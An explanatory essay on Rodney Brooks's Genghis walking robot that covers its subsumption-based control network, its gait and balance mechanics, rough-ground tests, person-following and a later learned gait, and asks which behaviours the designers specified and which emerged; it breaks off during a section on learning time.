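# Emergent and designed behaviour in robots: Brooks's 1989 walking robot and what evolved controllers reveal about their designers

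## What did Brooks set out to show with a walking robot?

Genghis is a six-legged walking robot from the late 1980s, about 35 centimetres long and weighing roughly a kilogram. It walks over rough ground and can follow a person moving slowly in front of it. Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), programmed its controller, the part that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Brooks (1989) described the controller piece by piece in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* and used it to argue that many simple reflexes, with little central control, are enough to make a robot walk.

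Brooks did not name the robot in that paper. Brooks and Flynn (1989) called it Genghis in *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, and reported that two people had done most of the building and debugging, within twelve weeks of the first idea. Brooks also supervised a bachelor's thesis on the robot, Angle's *Genghis, a six legged autonomous walking robot* (1989). The journal *Neural Computation* had Brooks's manuscript by 30 September 1988, and MIT issued its own version, *A Robot that Walks* (1989), the following February, so some later accounts are more than two years off in dating the robot to 1991.

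### Sense, model, plan, act

Before Brooks, most people who built mobile robots divided the controller by function. One program interpreted the sensor readings, the next merged them into a model of the surroundings, a third used the model to plan a course of action, and the last carried out the plan. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, described this kind of division as the dominant view in artificial intelligence in the mid-1980s. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, called it the sense-model-plan-act framework.

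The best-known robot of this type was Shakey, a wheeled machine that the Stanford Research Institute in California developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey carried a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors, and a radio link connected it to a large stationary computer. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, called its model of the world the heart of its software. The model held statements in formal logic, such as that a given door was open. In a typical run, someone typed in a goal, such as moving a certain block to a certain place. Vision programs looked for edges in the camera picture, located objects and updated the model. A planning program called STRIPS then searched for a sequence of actions that, according to the model, would achieve the goal. An executive program ran the actions and monitored the results.

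The team worked in a setting that it described as "real, but contrived" in a report that Nilsson reprinted. It painted the blocks red, grey and white so that neighbouring faces would contrast, chose floor tiles without visible markings, and relied on even overhead lighting to avoid shadows. A dark moulding along the foot of the walls made the edge of the floor easy to find.

Brooks thought that these precautions explained much of the success. A complete model is easy to build in bare rooms with a few painted blocks, and he believed people had wrongly assumed that better vision programs would eventually supply such models for ordinary rooms. Twenty years later, he wrote, no mobile robot working in an ordinary office had matched everything Shakey could do. He also objected to the pace, writing in *New Approaches to Robotics* that a single pass from sensing to action could often take one to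 five minutes or more. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) wrote in *Shakey the robot* that on a very good day Shakey could form and carry out a plan over a period of hours; if someone moved a chair in the meantime, the plan would no longer match the room.

Some of Brooks's better evidence came from outside his own laboratory. In the early 1980s the US Defense Department's research agency funded a vehicle meant to drive itself along a paved road. The first programs built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path through it, but they sometimes got the road "ludicrously wrong", as Brooks put it. Two teams then dropped the model and got their vehicles to drive using programs that found the road in the camera image and steered to stay on it.

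Shakey's own builders remember a less rigid machine. In *Shakey*, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) explain that routines such as going through a door were tables of conditions and actions. The program scanned a table from the top, performed the action beside the first condition that held, and started again, so it kept trying after a step had failed. The executive program could detect when something had gone wrong and replan, and it could take advantage if chance had left the robot nearer its goal than expected. Shakey's software also had layers, a first for a robot according to the same account, so Brooks did not invent layering. In Shakey, though, the upper layers called the lower ones, and a routine for going through a door did nothing until the executive program invoked it.

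### Behaviours instead of stages

Brooks had a practical objection to controlling a robot through a chain that runs from sensors to a model, then a plan, then motors. The robot can do nothing until every link exists, and a change to one link can force changes in its neighbours. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) proposed dividing the control problem into behaviours such as avoiding objects, wandering and exploring. Each behaviour has its own path from sensors to motors and needs only the sensing its task requires.

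Brooks ranked the behaviours he wanted in eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders about without hitting anything, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. At the highest level it reasons about how objects in the world behave. The builder makes a complete controller for level 0, debugs it thoroughly and then leaves it unchanged. For level 1, the builder adds a second layer that can read signals inside the first and replace them with its own. When the second layer stops interfering, the original signals get through again. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because a higher layer subsumes, or takes over, the role of the lower ones.

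Brooks and Flynn describe how the layers of Brooks's first robot worked together. The bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from whatever had caused it. The next layer picked a random heading about every ten seconds, added it to those pushes, and sent on the sum instead of the pushes alone, so the robot wandered while keeping clear of obstacles. In a 1985 MIT memo with the same title as the 1986 paper, Brooks had demonstrated the scheme only on a simulated robot. By the time the journal version appeared, a real one was moving around the laboratory and its machine rooms.

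Two practical benefits of layering mattered most to Brooks. The robot works, in a limited way, as soon as its first layer does, and if a higher layer fails to produce an answer in time, the lower layers still produce sensible but less sophisticated behaviour. In 1986 he still accepted models. Level 3 on his list that year is to build a map and plan routes with it, and he called map making crucial. By 1989, however, he and Flynn had dismissed world modelling as impractical and unnecessary. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks argued that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date, and that the trick is to sense it often enough.

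### What the walking robot was meant to prove

Shakey's designers decided at the outset that the engineering of limbs was irrelevant to their problem. In a later report, which Nilsson also reprinted, they compared the robot's ready-made routines to built-in animal abilities such as walking and eating, which a planner could take for granted. Brooks instead broke walking down into its parts.

Legs were also a harder test of his method than wheels. His earliest robots had a few sonar sensors and two motors, whereas Genghis has two motors on each of six legs, and all twelve have to work together or the robot falls over. The legs also have to step in a suitable order, and this order and its timing are called a gait. In the tripod gait, which is seen in insects, the front and rear legs on one side step together with the middle leg on the other side while the remaining three hold up the body, and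 then the two sets swap. Genghis can use this gait and others.

Brooks sketched the controller that a more conventional designer might have written for his walking robot, Genghis. It would keep a central record of the robot's position and orientation. A path planner would issue new coordinates for the body, and other programs would turn these into instructions for each leg. Genghis's actual controller is a network of small units that exchange short messages over fixed wires. Most of the units deal with only one leg. The network keeps no central record of the robot's position, or even a record for each leg, since different parts of it drive the two motors of a single leg.

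The main claim of the 1989 paper is that walking can emerge from such a network. "Emergent" has several competing definitions, but for now a behaviour of the whole robot can be called emergent if no single part of the controller specifies it. The robot's progress across the floor is an example because, as Brooks noted, nothing in the controller explicitly specifies a trajectory for the body. Brooks aimed the claim partly at biologists studying insect walking, who had suggested that reflexes with little central control could not produce it. He offered the robot as an existence proof that such reflexes could produce walking.

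Brooks also claimed that the builders reached the final network in eight steps, from a robot that only stands up to one that turns towards a moving person. They had a working robot after each step and never altered what was already there. With Shakey, by contrast, there would have been nothing to test without the planner or the vision program.

Brooks also reported that the robot's highest-level behaviour, following a person, needed no different kind of machinery from lifting a leg. No part of the robot had to represent its target and decide to pursue it. The units that make the robot follow someone are the same sort as those that raise a leg, connected by the same sort of wire, and none of the messages they send refers to following. Nor did he need a central place to combine the readings of different sensors. Conflicts mostly arose later, between rival commands to the same motor, and the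 wiring resolved them there.

A single robot that walks without a powerful central controller is enough to refute the idea that walking requires one. It cannot show that insects manage without one, and Brooks limited his conclusions to "at least in the robot domain". He called the robot's networks "completely decentralized" in the abstract but wrote of "little central control" in the introduction. The second description is more accurate, since Brooks and Flynn acknowledge that something central has to sequence the lifting of the legs.

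The comparison with conventional control is weaker. Brooks complained that researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence built demonstrations and seldom ran controlled experiments, a complaint that also applies to Genghis. He measured later versions of his network against earlier ones, but nobody put a centrally planned controller into the same body and sent it over the same obstacle. Brooks wrote that "we believe" distributed control made the robot sure-footed on rough ground, and this caution seems right given the missing comparison.

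### "Carefully evolved" and "carefully designed"

Brooks called the robot's controller a "carefully evolved network" in the title of his 1989 paper and a "carefully designed series of networks" in the abstract. People thought of each addition, wired it in, tried it on the robot and corrected it. A reader who comes to the paper from later work on artificial evolution could easily misread "evolved" to mean that a program bred the controller.

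"Evolved" in Brooks's title means that people improved the network by hand, in small working additions. In the other sense of the word, a program evolves controllers by selection, varying many candidates and keeping those that score best. Brooks admitted that adding layers was a "simplistic and crude analogy" to evolution. In both, every stage has to function before the next one begins, but the engineer, unlike nature, has the benefit of what he called "a gentle debugging process". Brooks also wrote that animals are patched-together adaptations of earlier animals, full of leftovers. The builders of Genghis, by contrast, only added to a network and never had to rework an old part for a new use.

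Brooks appealed to evolution partly because of his view of which problems are hard. He dated single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, insects to 450 million, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million, and writing to less than 5,000. Most of that time went into producing creatures that move about and sense their surroundings, so he concluded that moving and sensing are the difficult part and that reasoning is "rather simple" once they are in place. The inference is loose, because natural selection was not directed towards reasoning, and an ability can take a long time to appear without being hard to produce. Brooks did consider a rival reading, that symbols were the great invention and engineers should start with them. He replied that robots built around symbols had so far performed worse than his.

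The other reason was to learn how networks might be built automatically. Brooks observed that animals are born with much of their skill, and that evolution can be regarded as a very long-term form of learning that put it there. He hoped that a sequence of networks, each a small and workable extension of the last, might give "a hint as to the requirements for automatically building massive networks". If every useful controller lies a short step from a simpler useful one, perhaps a program could take the steps. Genghis shows that such a sequence exists for one robot, with people choosing each step. Brooks had little to report on whether a program could find one unaided. In 1990 he listed the automatic construction of behaviours among the problems still to solve, and in 1991 he mentioned in a footnote that his laboratory had tried and failed to produce new behaviours by simulated evolution.

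Brooks admitted that nothing guarantees a useful result when simple behaviours interact, and that good results depend on "careful design of the simple behaviors and their interactions". That leaves open how much of the robot's competence its builders specified in advance. They decided that a raised leg should swing forward, but did not specify a path for the body. An onlooker sees only the walking, and Brooks had warned in 1986 that the complexity people find in a creature may come from its surroundings or from the observer.

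A second question is what a finished controller shows about the people who made it. Genghis's wiring diagram shows some of their choices, because somebody chose each connection. Brooks hoped that a program would eventually make those choices instead. People would still decide what counts as a good walk, what body the robot has and where the program tests candidate controllers, but these decisions are much harder to infer from the finished controller.

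## How does the robot's network make it walk?

Genghis walks by lifting some of its legs, swinging them forward and setting them down, while the legs still on the ground push backward. Each leg has its own set of controller units, with separate units for lifting, swinging and setting down. In simple walking, the six legs share only two units, one that starts the steps and one that makes the legs on the ground push backward whenever a leg swings forward.

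### The body and its computers

Each leg is rigid, with no knee, and two model-aeroplane motors turn it at the shoulder. The swing motor moves the leg forward and back, and the lift motor moves it up and down. Brooks labelled them alpha, for advance, and beta, for balance. Each motor turns until it reaches the target angle it is given. The builders used the motor's error signal, which depends on how far the motor is from its target, as a rough gauge of force, because the error stays large if something holds the leg back. The reading has only five bits, including the sign, and is useful only while the leg is not moving in the direction that motor controls.

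The robot also has two whiskers at the front and two inclinometers, one for pitch (tilting nose-up or nose-down) and one for roll (tilting sideways). Six infrared sensors face forward across an arc of 45 degrees and respond to warm things that move, such as people. The robot carries its batteries between its legs, so it needs no cable.

The robot carries four 8-bit microprocessors, and the whole system uses about one kilobyte of working memory and ten of permanent memory. Brooks explained in *New Approaches to Robotics* that three of the processors handle motor and sensor signals while the fourth runs the control network, so the network's units and wires exist only in software. He wrote that the compiler for such networks produced a scheduler "to simulate parallelism", which means that one chip works through the units in turn. The control is still distributed in the sense that no unit has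 access to the whole network.

### Units, messages and wires

Each unit is an augmented finite state machine (AFSM), or "machine" for short. A finite state machine is always in one of a few states and changes state according to its input. A turnstile, for example, unlocks when someone inserts a coin and locks again when they push through. Brooks added timers and registers, which each hold one small number. A machine can wait for an event, such as a message arriving or a timer running out. It can also test the numbers in its registers to choose between two next states, or compute a new number from them to store or send out. Some machines also read a sensor or send commands to a motor.

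Machines cannot read each other's registers, so they communicate only by sending messages. A message on Genghis is an 8-bit number, which allows 256 values. It goes into a register of the receiving machine and replaces whatever was there. The number's meaning depends on how the builders designed the machines at the two ends of the wire, so it could be an angle on one wire and a signal to start a step on another.

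A new layer can influence an older one by sending messages to a register that previously held a constant. It can also tap into an existing wire, in one of three ways:

- Inhibition: a message on the new wire blocks the old wire for a short time, and nothing gets through.
- Suppression: a message on the new wire blocks the old wire and takes the place of its messages. The receiving machine cannot distinguish it from a message of the original sender.
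- Defaulting: this is suppression with the priority reversed, so the new messages get through only while the old wire is silent.

These blocks are brief. *The Behavior Language; User's Guide* (Brooks, 1990), a manual for the programming language that replaced the one used on Genghis, gives their length as twice the system's basic time period. That period had been 0.04 seconds on every processor so far. A machine can send one message per period along a wire, so it can keep a block in place for as long as it keeps sending. Once it stops, the older messages get through again after 0.08 seconds. In the 1986 version of the architecture, a single message could block a wire for a long, preset time. Brooks shortened the blocks after work by his colleague Jon Connell suggested it. A useful consequence is that a higher layer that breaks down and stops sending messages also gives up control.

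The finished network has 57 machines. Each leg has an identical set of eight, which makes 48. Two more connect the whiskers to the front legs, and another two adjust the front and rear legs when the body pitches. The remaining five have no duplicates. Two of them coordinate walking, one steers, and two make the robot respond to people. Brooks and Flynn counted only these five as having any central role. The builders added all 57 machines in eight stages.

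| Stage | Machines added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | For each leg: swing position, lift position | 12 |
| Simple walking | For each leg: leg-down, advance, up-leg trigger. For the whole robot: balance, walk | 32 |
| Force balancing | For each leg: force, force-balancing | 44 |
| Leg lifting | For each leg: swing-force | 50 |
| Whiskers | One for each whisker | 52 |
| Pitch stabilisation | Forward pitch, backward pitch | 54 |
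| Prowling | Infrared, prowl | 56 |
| Steered prowling | Steer | 57 |

### Standing and simple walking

To stand, the robot needs only the two position machines on each leg. One holds a target angle for the swing motor, the other holds a target for the lift motor, and each sends its target to its motor. The builders chose starting values that make the robot stand up when it powers on.

The position machines also send any machine wired to them the last angle they commanded. Simple walking relies on these angles, not on measurements of where the legs actually are, so Brooks described it as walking "without any feedback".

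For simple walking, the builders first gave each leg a leg-down machine, which lowers the leg whenever it is not in its down position by writing a new target into the lift position machine. They then added a single balance machine, which adds up the swing angles of all six legs. An angle is positive if the leg points forward of straight out and negative if it points back. If the sum is positive, the balance machine sends every leg a small correction backward, and if it is negative, a small correction forward.

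Each leg also has an advance machine. When the leg is up, this machine suppresses the balance machine's messages and replaces them with its own, which swing the leg forward. The last machine in each leg's set is the up-leg trigger. When it receives a trigger message while the leg is down, it suppresses the leg-down machine's commands and sends the lift position machine the height to which the leg should rise. That height is stored in its own register and is constant for now.

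At this point, Brooks wrote, the robot "can very nearly walk". A trigger message to any one leg would set off a complete step. The up-leg trigger raises the leg, which causes the advance machine to swing it forward. This brings the sum of the leg angles above zero, so the balance machine moves the legs on the ground backward, which pushes the body forward. The leg-down machine then lowers the raised leg. Each machine reacts to a leg's angle or to a message rather than calling the next machine, and the sequence arises because each reaction creates the condition for the next.

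The walk machine supplies the triggers. The builders made two versions, and both complete a cycle of steps in 2.4 seconds. One produces the tripod gait by triggering three legs at once every 1.2 seconds. The other produces a ripple gait by triggering a different leg every 0.4 seconds, from back to front. The builders only had to replace this machine to change the gait, so the order of the steps seems the most obviously designed part of the walking.

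### The balance rule in numbers

Suppose the six leg angles add up to zero, and one leg then swings forward by an angle A while the other five stand on the ground. The sum rises to A, and the balance machine sends corrections until the sum is zero again. The swinging leg's advance machine suppresses the corrections to that leg, so the other five make the whole correction, each moving back by A/5. If A is 30 degrees, each of the five moves back by 6 degrees, and 30 − 5 × 6 = 0. Because their feet are on the ground, the body moves forward by the same A/5.

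In the ripple gait, each of the six legs steps once per cycle, and each step advances the body by A/5, so the body advances by 6 × A/5 = 1.2A per cycle. Each leg moves back by A/5 during each of the other five legs' steps, for a total of A, the same distance it moves forward in its own step.

In the tripod gait, three legs swing forward together, which raises the sum by 3A. The other three compensate by each moving back by A, so the body advances by A. This happens twice per cycle, for a total advance of 2A. Both gaits take 2.4 seconds per cycle, so for the same swing the tripod gait should be about two-thirds faster. If k legs swing at a time, each of the others moves back by kA/(6 − k), and the body advances by 6A/(6 − k) per cycle. Moving the legs in pairs would therefore advance the body by 1.5A per cycle.

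These figures illustrate an idealised case in which small swings of the leg are treated as distances along the ground, the feet don't slip, and each correction finishes within its step, while the swinging legs are still in the air. The timing matters because if the corrections came only after landing, all six legs would share them, and both gaits would advance the body by only A per cycle.

How close the real robot comes to the ideal depends on the size of the corrections, which Brooks did not report. Each correction depends only on the sign of the sum, so a big imbalance requires many small corrections in a row. At one message every 0.04 seconds, the balance machine can send at most ten between one lift and the next in the ripple gait and thirty in the tripod gait.

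The rule also centres the legs' movement. In steady walking, each leg should swing from A/2 behind the straight-out position to A/2 in front of it, because only then do the six angles add up to zero after every step. In the ripple gait, the legs end each step at 0.5A, 0.3A, 0.1A, −0.1A, −0.3A and −0.5A. The balance machine acts on the total and has no information about where each leg should be. The regular order of the steps spreads the legs out.

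### Rough ground

The 32-machine network makes the robot walk, but it does not adjust to the ground. When a foot comes down on an obstacle, the lift motor keeps pushing towards its preset angle and tips the whole body. Brooks reported that the robot pitched and rolled excessively.

The third stage, force balancing, makes the legs yield under high load. On each leg, a force machine monitors the load on the lift motor and discards the high readings that occur while the leg swings freely. If the load is too high, the force-balancing machine sends messages that raise the leg slightly. In Brooks and Flynn's example, a leg stepping on a pile of books meets high resistance before it reaches its target angle, and the new layer moves the target closer to the leg's current position. The old command to lower the leg remains and takes effect again on flat ground.

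To keep the leg-down machine from pushing the leg straight back down, the force-balancing machine also sends "move by zero" messages when the load is within a small acceptable range. These suppress the leg-down command and hold the leg in place. They join the up-leg trigger's wire by defaulting, so an ordinary command to take a step still has priority. Brooks conceded that this technique, known as active compliance, had caused a number of problems on earlier walking robots.

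The fourth stage adjusts how high the legs rise. High steps clear more obstacles but slow the robot down, so the builders kept the normal step low and added a swing-force machine, which measures the force on the swing motor while the leg moves forward. If the leg strikes something, the machine writes a larger number into the height register of the up-leg trigger, and the leg rises higher on its next step. After that step, the up-leg trigger restores the normal value.

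When a whisker touches an obstacle, its machine makes the front leg on the same side lift higher on its next step, before the leg hits the obstacle.

Pitch stabilisation, the sixth stage, corrects a fault that force balancing had introduced. When the body tilts steeply, most of its weight rests on the front or the rear legs. The force-balancing machines of those legs detect a heavy load and raise the legs slightly, which makes the robot sag and tilt further. The builders added one machine for forward pitch and one for backward pitch. Both read the pitch inclinometer, and when the tilt is large they inhibit the output of the force-balancing machines on the loaded legs, so those legs stay stiff.

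Brooks measured the effect of these additions on a flat surface with a single obstacle 5 centimetres high. He recorded the robot's inclinometer readings for 12 seconds and calculated their standard deviation, which increases the more the body rocks.

| Network | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Simple walking | 3.592 | 0.624 |
| With force balancing | 2.325 | 0.451 |
| After pitch stabilisation | 1.921 | 0.458 |

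Force balancing reduced the variation in pitch by about 35 per cent and the variation in roll by about 28 per cent. Adding pitch stabilisation reduced the variation in pitch by another 17 per cent, leaving it 47 per cent below the starting value. The variation in roll hardly changed, as expected, because the two new machines respond only to pitch.

This is reasonable evidence that the later networks kept this robot's body steadier than the earlier ones on this obstacle. The robot and the obstacle stayed the same, and the builders could run an earlier version of the network by switching off the machines added later. The larger differences are also in the direction we would expect from the design.

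The test was still very small. It lasted twelve seconds, only five cycles of steps, and Brooks did not report how many runs he made, how much they differed, or which gait the robot used. The inclinometers were also coarse, with 16 possible readings over a range of about 35 degrees, or a little more than 2 degrees per reading. Brooks gave no unit for the standard deviations, but if he calculated them from the raw readings, the standard deviation of pitch was about 8 degrees at first and a little over 4 at the end. All the roll values are smaller than one sensor increment, and the difference between 0.451 and 0.458 is meaningless.

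The last improvement in pitch is also hard to attribute. Brooks credited it to pitch stabilisation, but the builders had added leg lifting and whiskers in the meantime, and he gave no separate figures for their effects. If they were running in the final test but not in the earlier one, they could have caused part of the improvement.

A steadier body is also only one part of walking well. The figures do not cover how quickly the robot crossed the obstacle, how often it got stuck, or how it would do on loose stones or a slope. It would probably have trouble in some places, because no machine in the network reacts when a foot has nothing beneath it. A blocked leg also sends no signal to the walk machine, so the other legs keep stepping while it is stuck.

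The robot never calculates where to put its feet. Brooks and Flynn found that they could leave this out and rely on the legs' persistent movement to free the robot from awkward positions. They attributed this partly to its size. A small robot is strong for its weight and does not fall far if it misses a foothold, whereas a leg caught in a crack might be a disaster for a robot as big as a horse. Some of the robot's success on rough ground therefore comes from its body, and the same 54 machines might do much worse in a larger one.

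### Following a person

The two remaining stages make the robot respond to people. For prowling, the builders added an infrared machine and a prowl machine. The infrared machine reads the six infrared sensors and sends a message when it detects movement. The walk machine is unchanged and still sends triggers, but the prowl machine normally inhibits them, so no leg rises and the robot stands still. When a person walks past and the infrared machine detects the movement, the prowl machine briefly stops inhibiting the triggers, and the robot moves forward a little and then stops again.

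Steered prowling requires one more machine, the steer machine, which checks whether most of the infrared activity is on one side. If so, it sends a number to the swing position machines of the legs on that side, limiting how far back those legs can swing. They then push less than the legs on the opposite side, so the robot turns towards the activity. The limit returns to normal with every step of the leg, so the steer machine has to keep sending the number for as long as the turn should last. With this addition, Genghis can follow a person who walks slowly.

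The balance machine, added six stages earlier, should make the turn sharper. If the legs on one side stop short, the sum of the angles stays above zero for longer, so further corrections move the legs on the other side farther back. Brooks did not mention this effect, but it follows from the wiring.

Steering also shows that Brooks's rule of only adding to the network depends on earlier machines having registers that later ones can change. The steer machine needs only a few new wires because the swing position machines have a register for the rear limit and return it to normal at every step. Leg lifting likewise depends on the height register in the up-leg trigger. Brooks described the height register as part of the network for simple walking, but he first mentioned the rear limit at the eighth stage and did not say whether the swing position machines had it from the beginning. If they did,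 the builders must have left room for steering when the robot could only stand.

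## Which parts of the walking did the designers specify?

Genghis's designers chose the angle at which each leg rests, the load at which it yields and when it lifts. These choices are easy to find in this robot because each is set in a register, a wire or a piece of hardware. The designers did not specify a path for the body to follow.

| Feature of the walking | Where it comes from | Set by hand? |
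|---|---|---|
| Order and timing of the steps | Walk machine | Yes |
| Standing posture | Starting values in the position machines | Yes |
| A raised leg swings forward and comes down | Advance and leg-down machines | Yes |
| Height of a normal step | Constant in the up-leg trigger | Yes |
| Load at which a leg yields | Threshold in the force-balancing machine | Yes |
| Which of two conflicting commands wins | Wiring | Yes |
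| What the robot can sense | Choice and placement of sensors | Yes |
| Legs on the ground push back | Balance machine | The rule, but not the distance |
| Forward motion of the body | Steps, balance rule and grip on the floor | No |
| Adjustment to a particular obstacle | Reactions of single legs, and the obstacle's shape | No |
| Following a person | Three machines, the leg reflexes and the person | In no single machine |

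The gait is the clearest example of something the designers specified, because the walk machine triggers the legs on a fixed schedule, whatever they are doing at the time. The designers took the order of the steps in the tripod and ripple patterns from biology. Brooks described the tripod gait as well known and cited D. M. Wilson's 1966 review of insect walking.

Other choices are less visible. *Robust Agent Control of an Autonomous Robot with Many Sensors and Actuators*, a master's thesis that Ferrell wrote under Brooks's supervision, mentions that a triggered leg stays up for a preset time. Brooks and Flynn write that the wiring resolves conflicts between behaviours by giving each command a fixed priority, "specified by how the control system has been programmed". All six infrared sensors face forward and both whiskers are at the front, which makes sense only if the builders expected the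 robot to walk in one direction.

The designers specified only part of the balance rule. They decided that the legs on the ground should move back when another leg swings forward, but no register stores how far. In an idealised calculation, the distance depends on how many legs swing at once, so the walk and balance machines together determine the robot's speed. Anyone with the wiring diagram can still calculate that speed in a few lines, so a result can be predictable even if nobody specified it.

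### What no single machine contains

The forward motion of the body is Brooks's main example of something that appears nowhere in the controller. Brooks and Flynn explain that the legs moving back "happen to be touching the ground". The phrase "happen to" slightly understates the designers' role, since each leg has a machine whose only function is to put it on the ground. But the forward motion also depends on the ground itself. The simple walking network uses no feedback, so if someone held the robot in the air, its legs would make exactly the same movements without moving the body forward.

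The adjustment to obstacles is a better example. The builders specified how one leg reacts to a heavy load or a blocked swing. They did not list the lifts and tilts that take the robot over a particular pile of books, and could not have without knowing the pile. The sagging that force balancing caused on steep slopes was, by the working definition, as emergent as the walking, because no machine contained an instruction to sag. The builders kept the walking but added two machines to suppress the sagging.

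Following a person is the most doubtful of the three. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks drew attention to how "seemingly goal-directed behavior" arises in his robots from simpler behaviours that have no goals. In Genghis, however, the infrared, prowl and steer machines were there to make the robot respond to people, and Brooks and Flynn credited the first two with making it follow them. Suppose the builders had merged these three machines into one that starts the walking when something warm moves and shortens the push of the legs on that side. The robot would behave exactly as before, but a single machine would now contain nearly everything that makes it follow someone. Whether following counts as emergent would then depend on where the builders drew the boundaries between machines, which is a weakness of the working definition.

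The following also depends partly on the person. Brooks and Flynn wrote that Genghis follows "cooperative humans", and it would soon stand still if the person stepped out of its sensors' range. More playfully, they described the robot waiting until a person crosses its field of view: "Then he attacks." "Attacks" is an onlooker's description of a few legs pushing less than the others.

Spreading a behaviour over many parts of a controller also makes the behaviour harder to connect to anything new. Ferrell complained of this problem with turning on Genghis, which was "buried in other agents" (other parts of the controller). On Hannibal, the larger six-legged robot of Ferrell's thesis, turning had its own processes.

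### How decentralised was the network?

Brooks uses the phrase "completely decentralized" in his abstract, but he marked five machines in his wiring diagram as central control. These descriptions are consistent only if "decentralized" has a fairly narrow meaning.

Brooks is best read as denying that the robot had a program like Shakey's executive, which holds a description of the whole robot and calls up routines for its parts. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he conceded "some semblance" of central control for each motor, but said these controllers only pass on the messages that reach them, without trying to combine them. Even the walk machine fits this reading, because it has no information about whether a leg has moved and leaves the swing, the push and the landing to the reflexes.

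The phrase is wrong if it means that no machine deals with all the legs at once, because the walk and balance machines both do. The balance machine is arguably more central, since it also receives messages from all six legs.

The central share of the network depends partly on how the machines are counted. Five of the 57 machines are central, or about 9 per cent. But 48 of the 57 are six copies of the same eight, and the whisker and pitch machines also come in pairs. If each design is counted once, five of the 15 designs are central, or a third. In the network for simple walking, two of the seven designs are central. Neither count measures influence. Replacing one particular machine changes the whole gait, while losing one whisker machine would only make one front leg clumsier.

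Ferrell judged Genghis's walking controller "only partially distributed" because the leg reflexes were local but a central sequencer produced the gait. Ferrell meant the comparison with Hannibal to favour Hannibal, whose gaits all came from the same network, but Brooks's wiring diagram supports this description of Genghis.

This leaves a gap in Brooks's argument with the biologists. Genghis doesn't show that legs can settle into a stable order of stepping without a central source, because the builders supplied one, the walk machine. Testing that required removing it.

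### Learning when to lift a leg

Brooks then worked with Pattie Maes, who had been studying how a robot can select among competing behaviours. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, Maes and Brooks (1990) dropped the fixed sequence and had Genghis learn when each leg may swing. They wrote the program in the newer Behavior Language and tested it on the robot itself.

Switches added to the robot's belly closed when the body touched the floor, providing negative feedback. A small wheel, also added, trailed behind the robot and turned when it moved forward, providing positive feedback. Every behaviour received the same signals, so they did not directly indicate whether a behaviour that was active when the robot fell had caused the fall.

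The robot had twelve behaviours to coordinate, a forward swing and a backward swing for each of its six legs. Each behaviour could become active only when all the preconditions on its list held. These preconditions could specify only whether each leg was up or down. A list could require a leg to be up, require it to be down, or ignore it, so there were 3^6 = 729 possible lists for one behaviour and 12 × 729 = 8,748 across all twelve.

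The number is that small because each behaviour searches for its own list. A program that searched through complete sets of twelve lists would have 729^12 possibilities, or about 2 × 10^34. But with separate searches, each behaviour gathers its evidence while the other eleven are still changing, so the method works only if useful patterns can be detected despite those changes.

To find such patterns, each behaviour keeps four counts for each kind of feedback:

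| | Behaviour active | Behaviour inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback received | j | k |
| No feedback | l | m |

From these it calculates a correlation:

(jm − kl) / √((j + k)(l + m)(j + l)(k + m))

The result is 1 if the feedback comes always and only when the behaviour is active, −1 if it comes always and only when the behaviour is inactive, and 0 if there is no connection. The program then goes through these steps:

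1. It calculates the behaviour's relevance, which is its correlation with positive feedback minus its correlation with negative feedback. A relevant behaviour gets more chances to become active. Swinging legs backward, for instance, should rarely coincide with forward movement of the wheel and so should gradually drop out.
2. It calculates the behaviour's reliability, meaning how consistent the results are when the behaviour is active. For each kind of feedback it takes the share of cases with feedback or the share without, whichever is larger. The lower of the two figures is the reliability.
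3. If the reliability is too low, some condition is probably missing from the list. The program picks one leg and monitors whether its being up or down correlates with the feedback.
4. If the correlation is strong, that condition joins the list. Otherwise the program moves on to another leg. Preconditions are therefore added one at a time, until the results are consistent enough.

In an invented example, one leg's forward swing is active in 20 of 40 time steps. The wheel turns in 15 of those steps and 5 of the others, so the correlation with positive feedback is (15 × 15 − 5 × 5) / 400 = 0.5. The belly touches the floor in 8 of the active steps and 2 of the inactive ones, which gives a correlation with negative feedback of about 0.35. The behaviour's relevance is 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15, so it is mildly useful. Its reliability is 0.6, because the belly stays off the floor in only 12 of the 20 active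 steps.

The program now monitors a neighbouring leg. Suppose that leg was up in 10 of the 20 active steps, and that all 8 falls happened in those 10. The correlation between the neighbour being up and the robot falling is then about 0.82. The program adds "neighbour down" to the list, and the robot no longer falls in the steps that remain allowed. This procedure doesn't require a model of balance or a calculation of where the robot's weight rests.

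### From a rule about neighbours to a gait

Genghis ended up with the rule that a leg swings only when its neighbours are down, which produced a tripod gait. Each leg has a neighbour across the body and one or two on its own side. The rule allows only one leg of each left-right pair to be up at a time, so at most three legs can be in the air together. Only two sets of three legs satisfy the rule, and the tripod gait alternates between them.

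The rule alone does not require that gait, since lifting one leg at a time would also satisfy it. Something else has to favour swinging as many legs as possible. The positive feedback could do this, because the body should advance farther per cycle when more legs swing at once. The rule also does not require the legs to alternate, but swinging a leg again when it is already forward would add little.

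In 1989 a programmer could find the tripod gait by reading the walk machine. In the learned controller, the same gait results from twelve lists of preconditions, together with the legs, the floor and the feedback. No single part specifies it, so it is emergent by the working definition. No machine sets the order in which the legs move, but the coordination is still not purely local, because every behaviour has access to the state of all six legs.

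The published descriptions differ slightly on what the robot learned. Maes and Brooks wrote that it had to coordinate its legs to walk forward. Brooks, in *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, a paper on the later robot Attila, recalled only that it learned to coordinate them "so as not to fall down". These descriptions are closer than they seem, because the robot kept a hand-written version of the balance rule. If it swung its legs forward without falling, it was already walking.

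### The value of one hint

Learning the gait took about ten minutes when the program monitored the legs in an order that ignored distance, and about 1 minute 45 seconds when each behaviour began by monitoring the legs nearest its own. At the old pace of 2.4 seconds per cycle, those times equal roughly 250 and 44 cycles of stepping.

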